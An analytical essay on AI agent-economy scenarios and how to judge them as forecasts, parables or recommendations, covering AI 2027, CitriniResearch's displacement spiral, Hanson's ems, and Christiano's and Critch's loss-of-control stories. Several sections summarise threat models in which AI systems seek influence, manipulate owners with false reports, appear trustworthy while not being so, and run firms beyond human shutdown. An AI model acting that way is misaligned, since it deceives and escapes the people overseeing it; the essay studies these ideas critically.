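# Scenarios of Economies Populated by AI Agents: What They Can and Cannot Show

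## What is an agent-economy scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An agent-economy scenario describes a possible near future in which AI systems do much of the work, trading and management that people do today. Investment analysts, forecasters and AI safety researchers have all written them. Some scenarios give the writer's best guess at what will happen. Others show how a particular chain of causes could play out, whether or not it ever does. Still others tell a story in which governments and companies do what the writer thinks they should. All three kinds look much alike, with dates, invented statistics and often a narrator looking back on events. But their writers are claiming different things, so a fact that refutes one scenario may not count against another.

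The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario forecast, meaning a story with dated events that the group offers as its best guess at what will happen. The story follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake humans at all tasks during 2027.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by CitriniResearch, which writes about markets, is a parable, a story told to show how a mechanism could work without claiming that it will happen. A scenario's mechanism is the chain of causes that leads from its assumptions to its outcome. Here it is a displacement spiral, in which AI layoffs cut consumer spending and the lost sales push firms to replace more workers with AI. CitriniResearch wrote the piece as a memo from June 2028 but called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the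 preface.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation scenario, a story of what its authors think should happen. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

### Agents, scenarios and forecasts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. One example is an assistant that receives the request "order me a burrito" (taken from *AI 2027*), finds a restaurant on a delivery site, fills in the order and returns to the user only to confirm the purchase. A chatbot that turns bullet points into an email for its user to send is not an agent. In *AI 2027*, agents are still clumsy in mid-2025. The agents that CitriniResearch imagines for 2027 run in the background without waiting for a request, look for a cheaper insurer every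 year and do business with other agents.

A scenario also needs a threshold for how capable an agent must be before it matters to the economy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defines "economically useful agents" in its AI scenarios as those that can reliably plan and carry out, on their own, well-defined mental tasks that take more than five steps and are typical of low-to-average paying jobs. They must also roughly match humans on standard tests of agents.

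An agent economy is one in which AI agents carry out a large share of work, trade or management, though there is no agreed threshold for a large share. The term covers economies in which agents run firms as well as those in which people run firms and use agents to shop.

A scenario describes a course of events that might happen, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability and a way to check it. A scenario can be a hundred pages long and contain no forecasts in this strict sense. A forecast doesn't need a story. For example, "there is a 20% chance that US unemployment exceeds 8% in December 2027" is complete if everyone agrees on which unemployment figures to use.

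### What would show each kind wrong

Events can refute a scenario forecast. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington late that year, and anyone can look up whether these things happened. It is harder to decide how much a wrong prediction counts against the whole scenario. Kokotajlo considers the probability of literally this scenario extremely small, and expects only broad similarities between the story and what happens. He sets no threshold for "broad similarities", so a critic and an admirer can look at the same year and both feel confirmed. Checking the story's claims one at a time avoids this problem.

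A parable rests on a conditional claim that an outcome follows if stated assumptions hold. Low unemployment in June 2028 would therefore not refute CitriniResearch's scenario, since the assumptions may not have come true. An economist could refute it by showing that a step in its reasoning fails, for example that firms could not keep buying more AI while their own customers ran short of money. The spiral would then stop, and the scenario would fail even as an account of what could happen. Mass unemployment in 2028 would not prove the mechanism either, because an ordinary banking crisis could produce the same unemployment rate.

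The fact that governments are not following a recommendation scenario is no objection to it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that *Plan A* assumes the government does what he and his colleagues recommend. A critic has to argue that some step would fail even if governments tried it, that another plan would do better, or that the plan's goal is a bad one. The last argument is partly about values, which no observation can settle. But the AI Futures Project also says the plan is plausible enough to aim for, which is a weak claim about likelihood that a critic can reasonably challenge.

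### How to score a forecast

The usual way to grade forecasts comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950, for statements like "a 20% chance of rain". Let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the version that most forecasters now use, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. (Brier's own version comes out twice as large for yes-or-no events.) Someone who gives 20% to an event that does not occur scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the event does occur, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

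A single score shows very little, since a 20% event happens one time in five and a good forecaster will sometimes look foolish. The average over many questions is what counts. Take ten questions, with a forecast of 20% on each, and let two of the ten events happen. The average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. A bolder forecaster who gave all ten events 0% would average 0.20, and one who gave them all 50% would average 0.25. In general, if an event has a true chance *q*, the expected score for a forecast *p* is

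(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't influence the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. So forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Exaggerating it or hedging towards the middle worsens their score on average.

Most of *AI 2027* cannot go straight into this formula. For example, "The stock market has gone up 30%" has a date and a number but no *p*. A reader can measure how far off it was but cannot tell whether the writers were 90% or 15% sure of it. They say more about some central questions, naming 2027 as their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), with median estimates somewhat later. The AI Futures Project also offers to find a bet with anyone who disagrees with one of its forecasts. A bet supplies the missing *p*, because a person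 who will accept nothing worse than four-to-one odds implies a probability of 20%.

Scoring the story as a whole would be pointless, because its authors could earn a nearly perfect score by saying it was unlikely to happen. If they gave the exact sequence of events a 0.1% chance and it did not happen, their Brier score would be 0.000001, where 0 is perfect.

CitriniResearch's memo can't be scored as a forecast. It opens with US unemployment at 10.2%, but the firm attached no probability to that figure and said it was not a prediction. If a reader supplied a probability, the score would measure the reader's judgment. The memo's underlying conditional claim is also harder to grade than an ordinary forecast, because its condition may never be met. A forecaster could say "if firms replace a tenth of their office staff with AI, there is a 70% chance that consumer spending falls", but if firms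 never do so, the forecast can't be scored.

Publishing a scenario, or even a proper forecast, can change the events it describes, an effect called reflexivity. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the predicted harm, the forecaster may get a bad score even though the warning was useful.

### Forecast or fiction

Critics have called *AI 2027* science fiction. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo answered that the difference is the writer's aim. Most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, he said, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen. He conceded that the blogger Scott Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more engaging, but said the events in it remained the team's best guess. He added that five people had worked on it more or less full-time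 for over half a year, using trend extrapolations and war games.

An outsider cannot easily check a writer's aim, and a sincere forecaster may still drift towards whatever makes a better plot. The dates in a scenario are easier to check. Kokotajlo pointed out that when two people each write a dated scenario, even a one-page one, they can find the month in which their scenarios diverge and wait to see who was right.

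He also called most fiction dangerous to learn from because it deliberately misrepresents reality. This seems too harsh on parables. A physics exercise about a frictionless slope also deliberately misrepresents reality, but students learn from it because they know what it leaves out. The danger is greater when readers cannot tell what the writer simplified. Other writers on AI's future draw the line less sharply than Kokotajlo does. *Stories*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, has a separate group of "vignettes and fables" that explore ideas more directly than its traditional short stories, and its author values fiction because it forces a writer to be concrete. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* likewise separates works written to understand the future of AI from mainstream entertainment.

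AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI may develop, also ran the workshop at which Kokotajlo first noticed the two approaches. In the interview he connects the workshop with his joining the group in 2019, but he warns that his memory is rusty. The year was almost certainly 2021, because his announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), gives the dates as 25 and 26 June of that year and mentions a trial day some months earlier. Participants met online, wrote short future histories, criticised the implausible parts of each other's work, revised, and repeated the process. One sample objection was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" *AI Vignettes Project* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the main purpose as checking that abstract views about AI, including views about extinction and safety, have at least one plausible concrete version.

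People interpreted the instructions in two ways. Some, including Kokotajlo, wrote timelines that began in the present and attached dates to events. Many others wrote stories about an invented character, such as a woman talking to her AI husband one day in 2035. Such a story may capture something about life with AI that a timeline misses, but it doesn't give readers a date on which to check it.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) grew out of Kokotajlo's own timeline, and he described it as the most realistic future history he could manage. He wrote 2022 first, then took that year as given and wrote 2023, and so on. *AI 2027* was also written period by period, except that the team threw away the first complete version and started over. Each stage is thus a guess about what follows if the earlier guesses were right.

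### Kahn, Wack and the use of several scenarios

Planners wrote scenarios long before anyone wrote them about AI agents, usually without trying to predict the future. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, trace the method to military planning, public policy and business strategy in the 1950s. Its best-known early practitioner was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who thought through ways a nuclear war might start when there was no record of such wars from which to calculate odds. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points. Such a scenario should show how a situation could come about step by step, and what each party could do at each step to prevent it or help it along.

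Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where managers in the early 1970s were used to a cheap, steadily growing oil supply. His team wrote several futures, including some in which the producing countries held back oil and the price jumped. They also spelled out what would have to go right for the familiar world to continue, and Wack found that it would take three miracles at once. The price shock of 1973 made the exercise famous. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that he had wanted to change how managers saw the world, though people often retell the exercise as a successful prediction. He thought that picking the likeliest future would not have changed their view, and that his early scenarios had failed because they only laid out uncertainties that everyone already knew about.

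Readers can compare two or three contrasting scenarios to see which assumption changes the outcome, but with a single scenario they have to work this out for themselves.

Some current work on AI follows the older model. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five futures to help policymakers decide under deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations explains that the team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the US and China launch an all-out race. The team threw out any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into types. Readers should not infer odds from the result, because the team selected partly for relevance. For example, it dropped worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale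 misuse. It did not consider these worlds unlikely, but thought that cases of misuse were more relevant to policy. Bad outcomes may therefore be common in the set because planners need to think about them.

Barnett and colleagues also report that scenarios can be divided by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. *AI 2027* is about what will happen, and *Plan A* is about how to reach a target. CitriniResearch's memo is about what can happen, although a planner in Wack's tradition would have wanted at least one more story alongside it.

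### One text, several kinds of claim

These labels describe what a text mainly is, and almost all texts are a mix. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes wise choices "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, but its rivals still have to behave believably. America's side of the negotiation is therefore a recommendation, while China's response is a prediction of what a real government would do if it received the offer. A reader who likes the plan could still think the prediction is wrong.

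The same sorting works on single sentences:

| Claim | Kind of claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Dated best guess, without a probability | Compare with the index at year's end |
| White-collar workers drive about 75% of discretionary US spending (CitriniResearch) | Statement of fact inside a story | Look at spending data now |
| US unemployment reaches 10.2% in June 2028 (CitriniResearch) | Illustrative detail | Nothing to test |
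| Layoffs and lost sales feed each other without a natural brake (CitriniResearch) | Conditional claim | Examine each link in the chain |
| Washington proposes joint AI regulation to Beijing (Astral Codex Ten) | Recommendation | Compare with other plans |
| Beijing accepts (Astral Codex Ten) | Conditional prediction | Study China's interests, or make the offer |
| Inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips (Astral Codex Ten) | Estimate of feasibility | Audit sales records, run trials |

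CitriniResearch's disclaimer covers the third row and does not excuse an error in the second. The firm also still implies a claim about likelihood. It hopes to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", investors' term for rare and very bad outcomes, and preparing for an outcome only makes sense if it is likely enough to matter. CitriniResearch never gives a number for that probability.

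*AI 2027* is also mixed, although its authors say they aimed for accuracy throughout. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test results. They warn that the forecast is much less grounded after that, and that progress from an AI that can do a research engineer's job to one that beats everyone at everything could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story. The story then splits into two endings. The authors wrote the "race" ending first, following the course that seemed most plausible to them. For the "slowdown" ending, they decided in advance that humans would still be in control, then looked for the likeliest way to reach that outcome from the point where the endings split. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional claim, and they say explicitly that it is not a recommendation.

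Some details deserve even less confidence than their place in a forecast suggests. In the story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. When Sun asked how the team had arrived at such political outcomes, Kokotajlo said they had asked people in Washington, but nobody knew, so they went with a best guess.

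## What kinds of agent economy have writers imagined?

*AI 2027* and CitriniResearch's memo both start from AI products that people already use. Robin Hanson instead assumed a technology that nobody has built, and other writers asked where ordinary business competition would lead if machines could do every job in a firm. These imagined economies differ in who does the work, and even more in what happens to the people who are replaced.

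### Copied minds

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the model an "em", short for emulation. Its owner can copy it like any other file. Hanson then uses standard theories from economics and other sciences to work out what a world full of ems would look like.

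His main result is that copying drives wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em. Suppose an em earns *w* an hour and costs *c* an hour to run, counting electricity and computer rent. As long as *w* is higher than *c*, someone can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes *w* down, until *w* is about equal to *c* and copying is no longer profitable. Human wages rarely stay at subsistence level today, because raising a worker takes about twenty years and few parents do it for profit. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes the result as huge clans of ems, perhaps trillions in each, all copied from about 1,000 people. Most of them earn just enough to pay for their power and hardware.

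Cheap copying also speeds up growth. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, or a little under 5% growth a year. In Hanson's baseline, the em economy doubles at least once a month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 17 million-fold in two years. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that humans would all have to retire quickly, but that as a group they would be rich and keep getting richer. They could live on capital, since they could own most of the em world for a while.

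Most of the book's detail assumes that findings about people apply to ems because ems are copies of people. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose to copy unusual people, humble workaholics with little personal life, so most of the detail would be the opposite of what the book describes. Scott Alexander went further and expected owners to edit and drug ems until nothing recognisably human was left. Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which matter at work too. He argued that removing all this would make ems worse at their jobs.

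This is a good reply for the first ems, which nobody would know how to redesign, but it is weaker for later ones. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that if someone edited an em to do the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. Many such small edits could produce the outcome Alexander predicted.

Caplan raised two more objections in a follow-up on Econlib (2016), one of them about safety. Hanson had suggested that ems might leave human property alone because they would share legal and financial systems with humans. Caplan objected that ems would think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had just a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. Hanson replied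 that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what came after the year or two that the em era might last. Caplan made up the 0.5%, and his calculation assumes that every generation carries the same risk, when stable laws might lower it over time. But it does show that a low risk per generation can add up to a high risk per human year if generations pass that quickly.

Caplan also objected to the growth rate. He put the chance of the economy doubling every month at one in a million or less, even if ems existed, because growth that fast would run into many bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources. Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, but they make Caplan's estimate look overconfident.

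The book's economics has held up better than its premise that AI would produce little of interest before brain emulation arrived. In 2016 the writer Calum Chace called it dogmatic to insist on that premise. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, that this was no more dogmatic than Chace's opposite estimate. Ten years later, companies sell AI agents and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument still applies because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy, and software agents are.

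It also needs someone to pay for the work. In a comment on Caplan's follow-up, Bill Woolsey asked why anyone would want so many ems and why humans, if they are in charge, would let hardware for still more ems use up all the economy's resources.

### Firms that sell only to each other

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander had already imagined an economy that could run without anyone wanting what it produces. He keeps Hanson's fast growth but replaces the human-like ems with AI that can do any job and does not suddenly become superintelligent. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

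The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company does the same, the economy can keep opening mines and building factories without serving anyone.

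The essay's central claim is that an economy can do without human customers. Alexander's simplest illustration has two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep trading and expanding even if no one else wants steel or robots.

He then argues against his own idea. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve people at least indirectly. No one has a reason to finance a closed loop. Ownership should likewise always trace back to human shareholders. This leaves accidents and gradual drift as ways companies could stop serving people. If a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and a shopper, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine may be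 doing something no shopper would want. As a rough illustration, if each layer kept 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would be left after a hundred. Real supply chains probably do better, because customers complain and switch suppliers.

A reader named Graeme objected that consumers can't be replaced, because there are billions of people, and even if workers became obsolete, some extremely rich owners would still buy things. Alexander had conceded most of this in the essay, which he wrote as a parable rather than a forecast. He thought the economy would probably still overwhelmingly serve humans unless something went wrong. He also didn't expect this future, because superintelligence would probably come out of a laboratory before such an economy could form around it.

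Another of his examples is more convincing. Suppose someone writes a ride-hailing app that takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays a small bounty to anyone who provides the computing power to run it. A government could arrest the programmer, but it could shut down the company only by arresting every driver and passenger. The company would be out of control while still having plenty of human customers, so an agent economy can become harmful without losing its customers first.

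### Losing control while business is good

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control of an economy that keeps making them richer. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He assumes that machine learning helps most with goals people can measure. For example, an advertiser can try thousands of messages and keep whichever sells most, but there is no similar test for whether a purchase made the buyer's life better.

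As AI improves, Christiano expects a widening gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and our ability to pursue goals that are not. In his scenario, companies pursue profit, and eventually the most profitable methods are manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms and try to use the money well, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For some time, people notice these failures and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complicated, finding better measures also comes to depend on trial and error, which requires a measurable target. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

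The other half of Christiano's story ends more abruptly. Training keeps whichever systems score well. These include systems that seek influence for its own sake, because they gain influence by doing a good job. Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy then favours those best at seeming so. The influence-seeking systems remain useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. In a war or a major cyberattack, some of them stop cooperating, which worsens the crisis and leads others to do the same.

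The slow half depends on people eventually losing the ability to correct bad measures. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted this in a comment on the post, since people could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the in-between world was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people without it would soon lose control altogether. Christiano had already written in the same discussion that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that his post was about what happens if they fail. The post is therefore less gloomy than its title suggests.

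Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, blames competition between firms. The story in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with software that helps managers run companies. ("Multipolar" means that power is spread among many AI-equipped groups, whereas in *AI 2027* one company leads.) The software can soon do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that keep people in charge are slower and fall behind. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with each other, and in time they form a "production web" that can run without input from other companies.

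Critch's production web sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can convince a court that it harms consumers. Its firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to trace. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, everyone depends on the firms' facilities and nobody can shut them down. The firms then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

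Critch tells the story several times, changing the details but not the ending. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and survive, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the strict ones either relax their rules or decline. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and that person catches up, whoever it is. He concludes that fixing one company or one AI system might change little, and that society also has to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them. The comparison explains the idea well, but the multiple versions support it less than they seem to, because Critch chose the ending each time.

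Christiano questioned the central step, in which firms end up working against their shareholders. A firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade quickly and produce efficiently, he wrote. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to its board, and why it would let people run out of food and oxygen while there was still plenty of electricity for factories. He also thought a firm could look after people and lose very little of its competitive edge.

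The effect of this cost depends on its size. Suppose two automated firms both earn 10% a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays 1% of its profits to people and reinvests the rest. After a century, the firm that pays nothing is only about 10% larger, so competition would hardly reduce the other firm's influence. If the second firm instead pays out half its profits, it ends up about a hundred times smaller than its rival, and competition would wipe out its influence.

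Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values would be a larger advantage early on. In his reply, an AI chief executive checks in with its board regularly until the meetings slow the company down and the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. The boards would all rather slow down together, but they fail to reach a deal, which antitrust law makes harder. Critch also objected to treating a system as either aligned or not. A system with a 99.99% chance of being right on each decision will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million decisions, because 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero.

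That calculation is valid only if errors pile up and nobody fixes them. The board story is stronger because it explains why the people with authority would stop fixing them, but it doesn't show that extinction would follow. A board that had skipped its meetings for two years could still call one when the drinking water began to run out, so Critch has to assume that by then it would be too late.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar case through argument rather than a story. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies depend on workers and customers, and states depend on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to keep people satisfied. None of these changes requires an AI that plots against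 people, and they can reinforce each other, for example when automated firms use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

The argument depends on the claim that people lose their influence when others stop needing their work. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Governments funded by oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens than governments that need to tax them. But pensioners in democracies have a great deal of political influence despite doing little paid work, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI could erode votes and property rights as well as wages. This gap is easier to notice in an argument than in Critch's story, where the reader is following events and may not stop to ask.

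### Putting a boundary around agent markets

If the danger is that AI agents trade too fast and too freely, one response is to control how their markets connect to the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies along two dimensions. An economy can be intentional, meaning that someone designed it, or emergent, meaning that it grew up as people adopted agents. It can also be permeable, meaning that it and the human economy affect each other, or impermeable.

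| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply join the existing economy | Agents trade mostly among themselves because dealing with humans is impractical |
| **Intentional** | Designed agent markets with regulated links to ordinary money | A sealed test economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think that the world is heading for the top left cell by default. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents that bargain over everything could cause collapses far beyond the stock market. The bottom right cell could look like the simulated economies proposed in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026). Officials could try out a tax reform on artificial households, firms and banks before enacting it, and only the findings would leave the simulation.

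Most real cases would fall between the columns. Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. They suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with rules and human oversight wherever someone exchanges it for ordinary money. A crash in the agent currency would then do less damage outside the agent economy.

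They give three examples of what agents might trade. In science, agents working for different laboratories pay each other for data, equipment and simulations, much like research funding but in much smaller and faster steps. In robotics, one robot pays another to do a job nearby, and a third agent with a wider view sells the second robot information about whether the price is fair. In the last example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday room for the same date. One gives way, receives agent currency as compensation, and later spends it on something its user cares about more.

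The holiday example also shows how the team would try to make such markets fair. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people starting with equal budgets and bidding for resources. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have someone else's goods and leftover money than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits, and the room is worth 30 credits to Ana and 60 to Ben. If Ben takes the room and pays Ana 20 credits, he has 80 credits and a room worth 60 to him, she has 120 credits, and neither would swap. Any payment from 15 to 30 credits would pass the test.

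If Ben's assistant is the better negotiator, it might get the room for 5 credits. Ana then has 105, and even though they started with equal budgets, she would rather have the room and Ben's remaining 95, which together are worth 125 to her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite early studies in which more capable assistants won better deals for their users. They also point out that an auction ignores the preferences of people who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them.

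The proposal depends most on someone being able to set the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", but they also say that no single actor controls it, because it results from everyone's choices together. A company that lets its agents trade freely may gain an advantage over one that keeps them behind a barrier. Critch's boards run into the same failure to agree. A separate currency could help or harm. In Tomašev and colleagues' proposal it shields people from crashes, while in Critch's story the switch to digital currencies makes regulators lose sight of what the firms are doing. Which it does depends on whether anyone supervises the exchange and can read the records.

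### Life inside the economy

Short fiction can show things these works leave out, such as what people do all day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long included very short stories about AI in his newsletter *Import AI*, under the title *Tech Tales*. Stories this short usually follow one person or one incident, so they don't need to explain where a country's income comes from, and readers can't learn from them whether the wider economy would work.

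Jon Evans's short story *An Optimist's Tale* (2026) covers more of the economy. Its main character is flying home from a silent retreat. Machines now do most of the farming, manufacturing, transport, retail and finance. Five years earlier, doctors cured his pancreatic cancer within a month. An "AI Dividend" gives everyone decent food, housing and medical care, and people in most jobs work four days a week.

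The world Evans imagines still has problems. People who had a few hundred thousand dollars in shares before the change are comfortable for life, while the dividend won't pay for a home in San Francisco or London. Volunteers in their twenties have to learn to cook at the retreat because robots have always cooked for them. The main character works at a state park, where he helps AI systems decide which visitors to let in, though they are usually right without him. He sometimes wonders whether they make dubious decisions on purpose so that he and his colleagues will feel useful. He is fairly sure they don't, but he can't check.

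The story depends most on the dividend, which Evans mentions in passing as something that already exists. To fund it, somebody had to tax or own the machines and keep doing so once most of the economy no longer needed human workers. A story doesn't have to explain how that happened, but without an explanation it can't show that this future is likely.

The future in Evans's story also looks a lot like the middle of Critch's fastest scenario. By the end of that scenario's first year, software organisations without human managers are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving away cars and yachts to homeowners who might object. Nearly everyone is delighted, and a person living in that year could write a diary as contented as Evans's story. People therefore can't tell from cheap goods and short working weeks which of the two futures they are in.

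### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

Nearly all of these writers assume that machines will do most work more cheaply than people and that firms that automate will beat those that don't. Most also assume that production keeps growing after people stop working. In Alexander's scenario, firms can buy from each other, and in Hanson's, humans live off capital. CitriniResearch instead describes a downward spiral that starts when laid-off workers stop spending.

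They disagree about what keeps people's claims on the output secure.

| Work | What people live on | What protects their claim |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | Returns on capital | Ems share legal and financial systems with humans |
| Slate Star Codex | Shares, perhaps given out by governments | Ownership leads back to humans, though regulation fails |
| Christiano | Growing wealth on paper | Very little, once AI advisers control what owners know |
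| Critch | Cheap goods from automated firms | Nothing, once boards stop checking and can't agree to slow down |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Existing incomes, with equal budgets for their agents | Rules at the boundary, if enough actors accept them |
| Evans | The AI Dividend, investments and part-time work | AI systems that accept human oversight and seem to dislike inequality |

The outcome depends on whether people can still control AI-run firms once those firms no longer need human labor. Hanson and Evans mostly assume that they can. Christiano and Critch describe ways in which people might lose control, but they disagree about the remedy. Christiano thinks the main task is to build AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend, because owners with such systems would notice the danger and act on it. Critch thinks that even reliable systems would lead to a bad outcome for people if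 their owners were racing each other, so he would put more effort into agreements between companies and between countries.

People can legally own wealth without controlling it. Hanson's retirees can sell their shares and spend the money as they like. Christiano's investors could hold exactly the same shares, but they depend on advisers who deceive them about how their money is used.

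## Can a story show that an economic mechanism would work?

CitriniResearch called its memo "a scenario, not a prediction", so the fair way to test it is to assume that AI agents spread as quickly as it describes, and check whether lost wages and lost sales would then keep causing more of each other. Within three weeks of the memo's publication in February 2026, economists had written objections to it and two papers had put similar ideas into equations.

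### From coding agents to bad mortgages

The memo's chain of events starts when coding agents become good enough for a competent developer to copy the main functions of a business program in weeks. Few corporate customers need to do this, because threatening to do it is enough to get a discount, which is 30% for one buyer. ServiceNow, a real company that sells workflow software, charges for each user, so when its clients lay off 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI. CitriniResearch stresses that each company is acting sensibly, because one that kept its staff would still decline, only more slowly.

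Next in the memo's scenario, a product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Thousands of people like her compete with existing drivers and push down their pay too. Professionals who still have jobs start saving more, in case they are next. In the memo's arithmetic, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%, because these workers spend much more than average. Laid-off workers use up their savings first, so the cut comes two or three quarters after the job losses. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales and protect their margins by replacing more staff with AI.

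Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for people ruin businesses that depend on customers not shopping around. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums that they earned from people who renewed without comparing prices. Commissions for home buyers' real estate agents fall from 2.5–3% to under 1%. Dozens of new delivery apps compete with DoorDash, and an AI agent checks them all. AI agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency.

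These changes hurt the companies and their staff but save customers money. On a $500,000 home, a commission of 1% instead of 2.5% saves the buyer or seller $7,500. CitriniResearch traces how the companies' losses spread through the economy but says almost nothing about how customers spend the money they save.

The damage then reaches lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, had financed buyouts of software firms on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. When customers stop renewing, the customer-service software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some of the money for such loans came from households' annuities, through life insurers that the fund managers own, so the insurers need new capital just as markets are falling. Homeowners who had excellent credit when they took out their mortgages are also in trouble,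 because they no longer have the incomes on which the bank relied. The government, which collects most of its revenue from wages, has less money for aid, and Congress argues about what to do. The memo ends with mortgage delinquencies rising but still well below their 2008 level.

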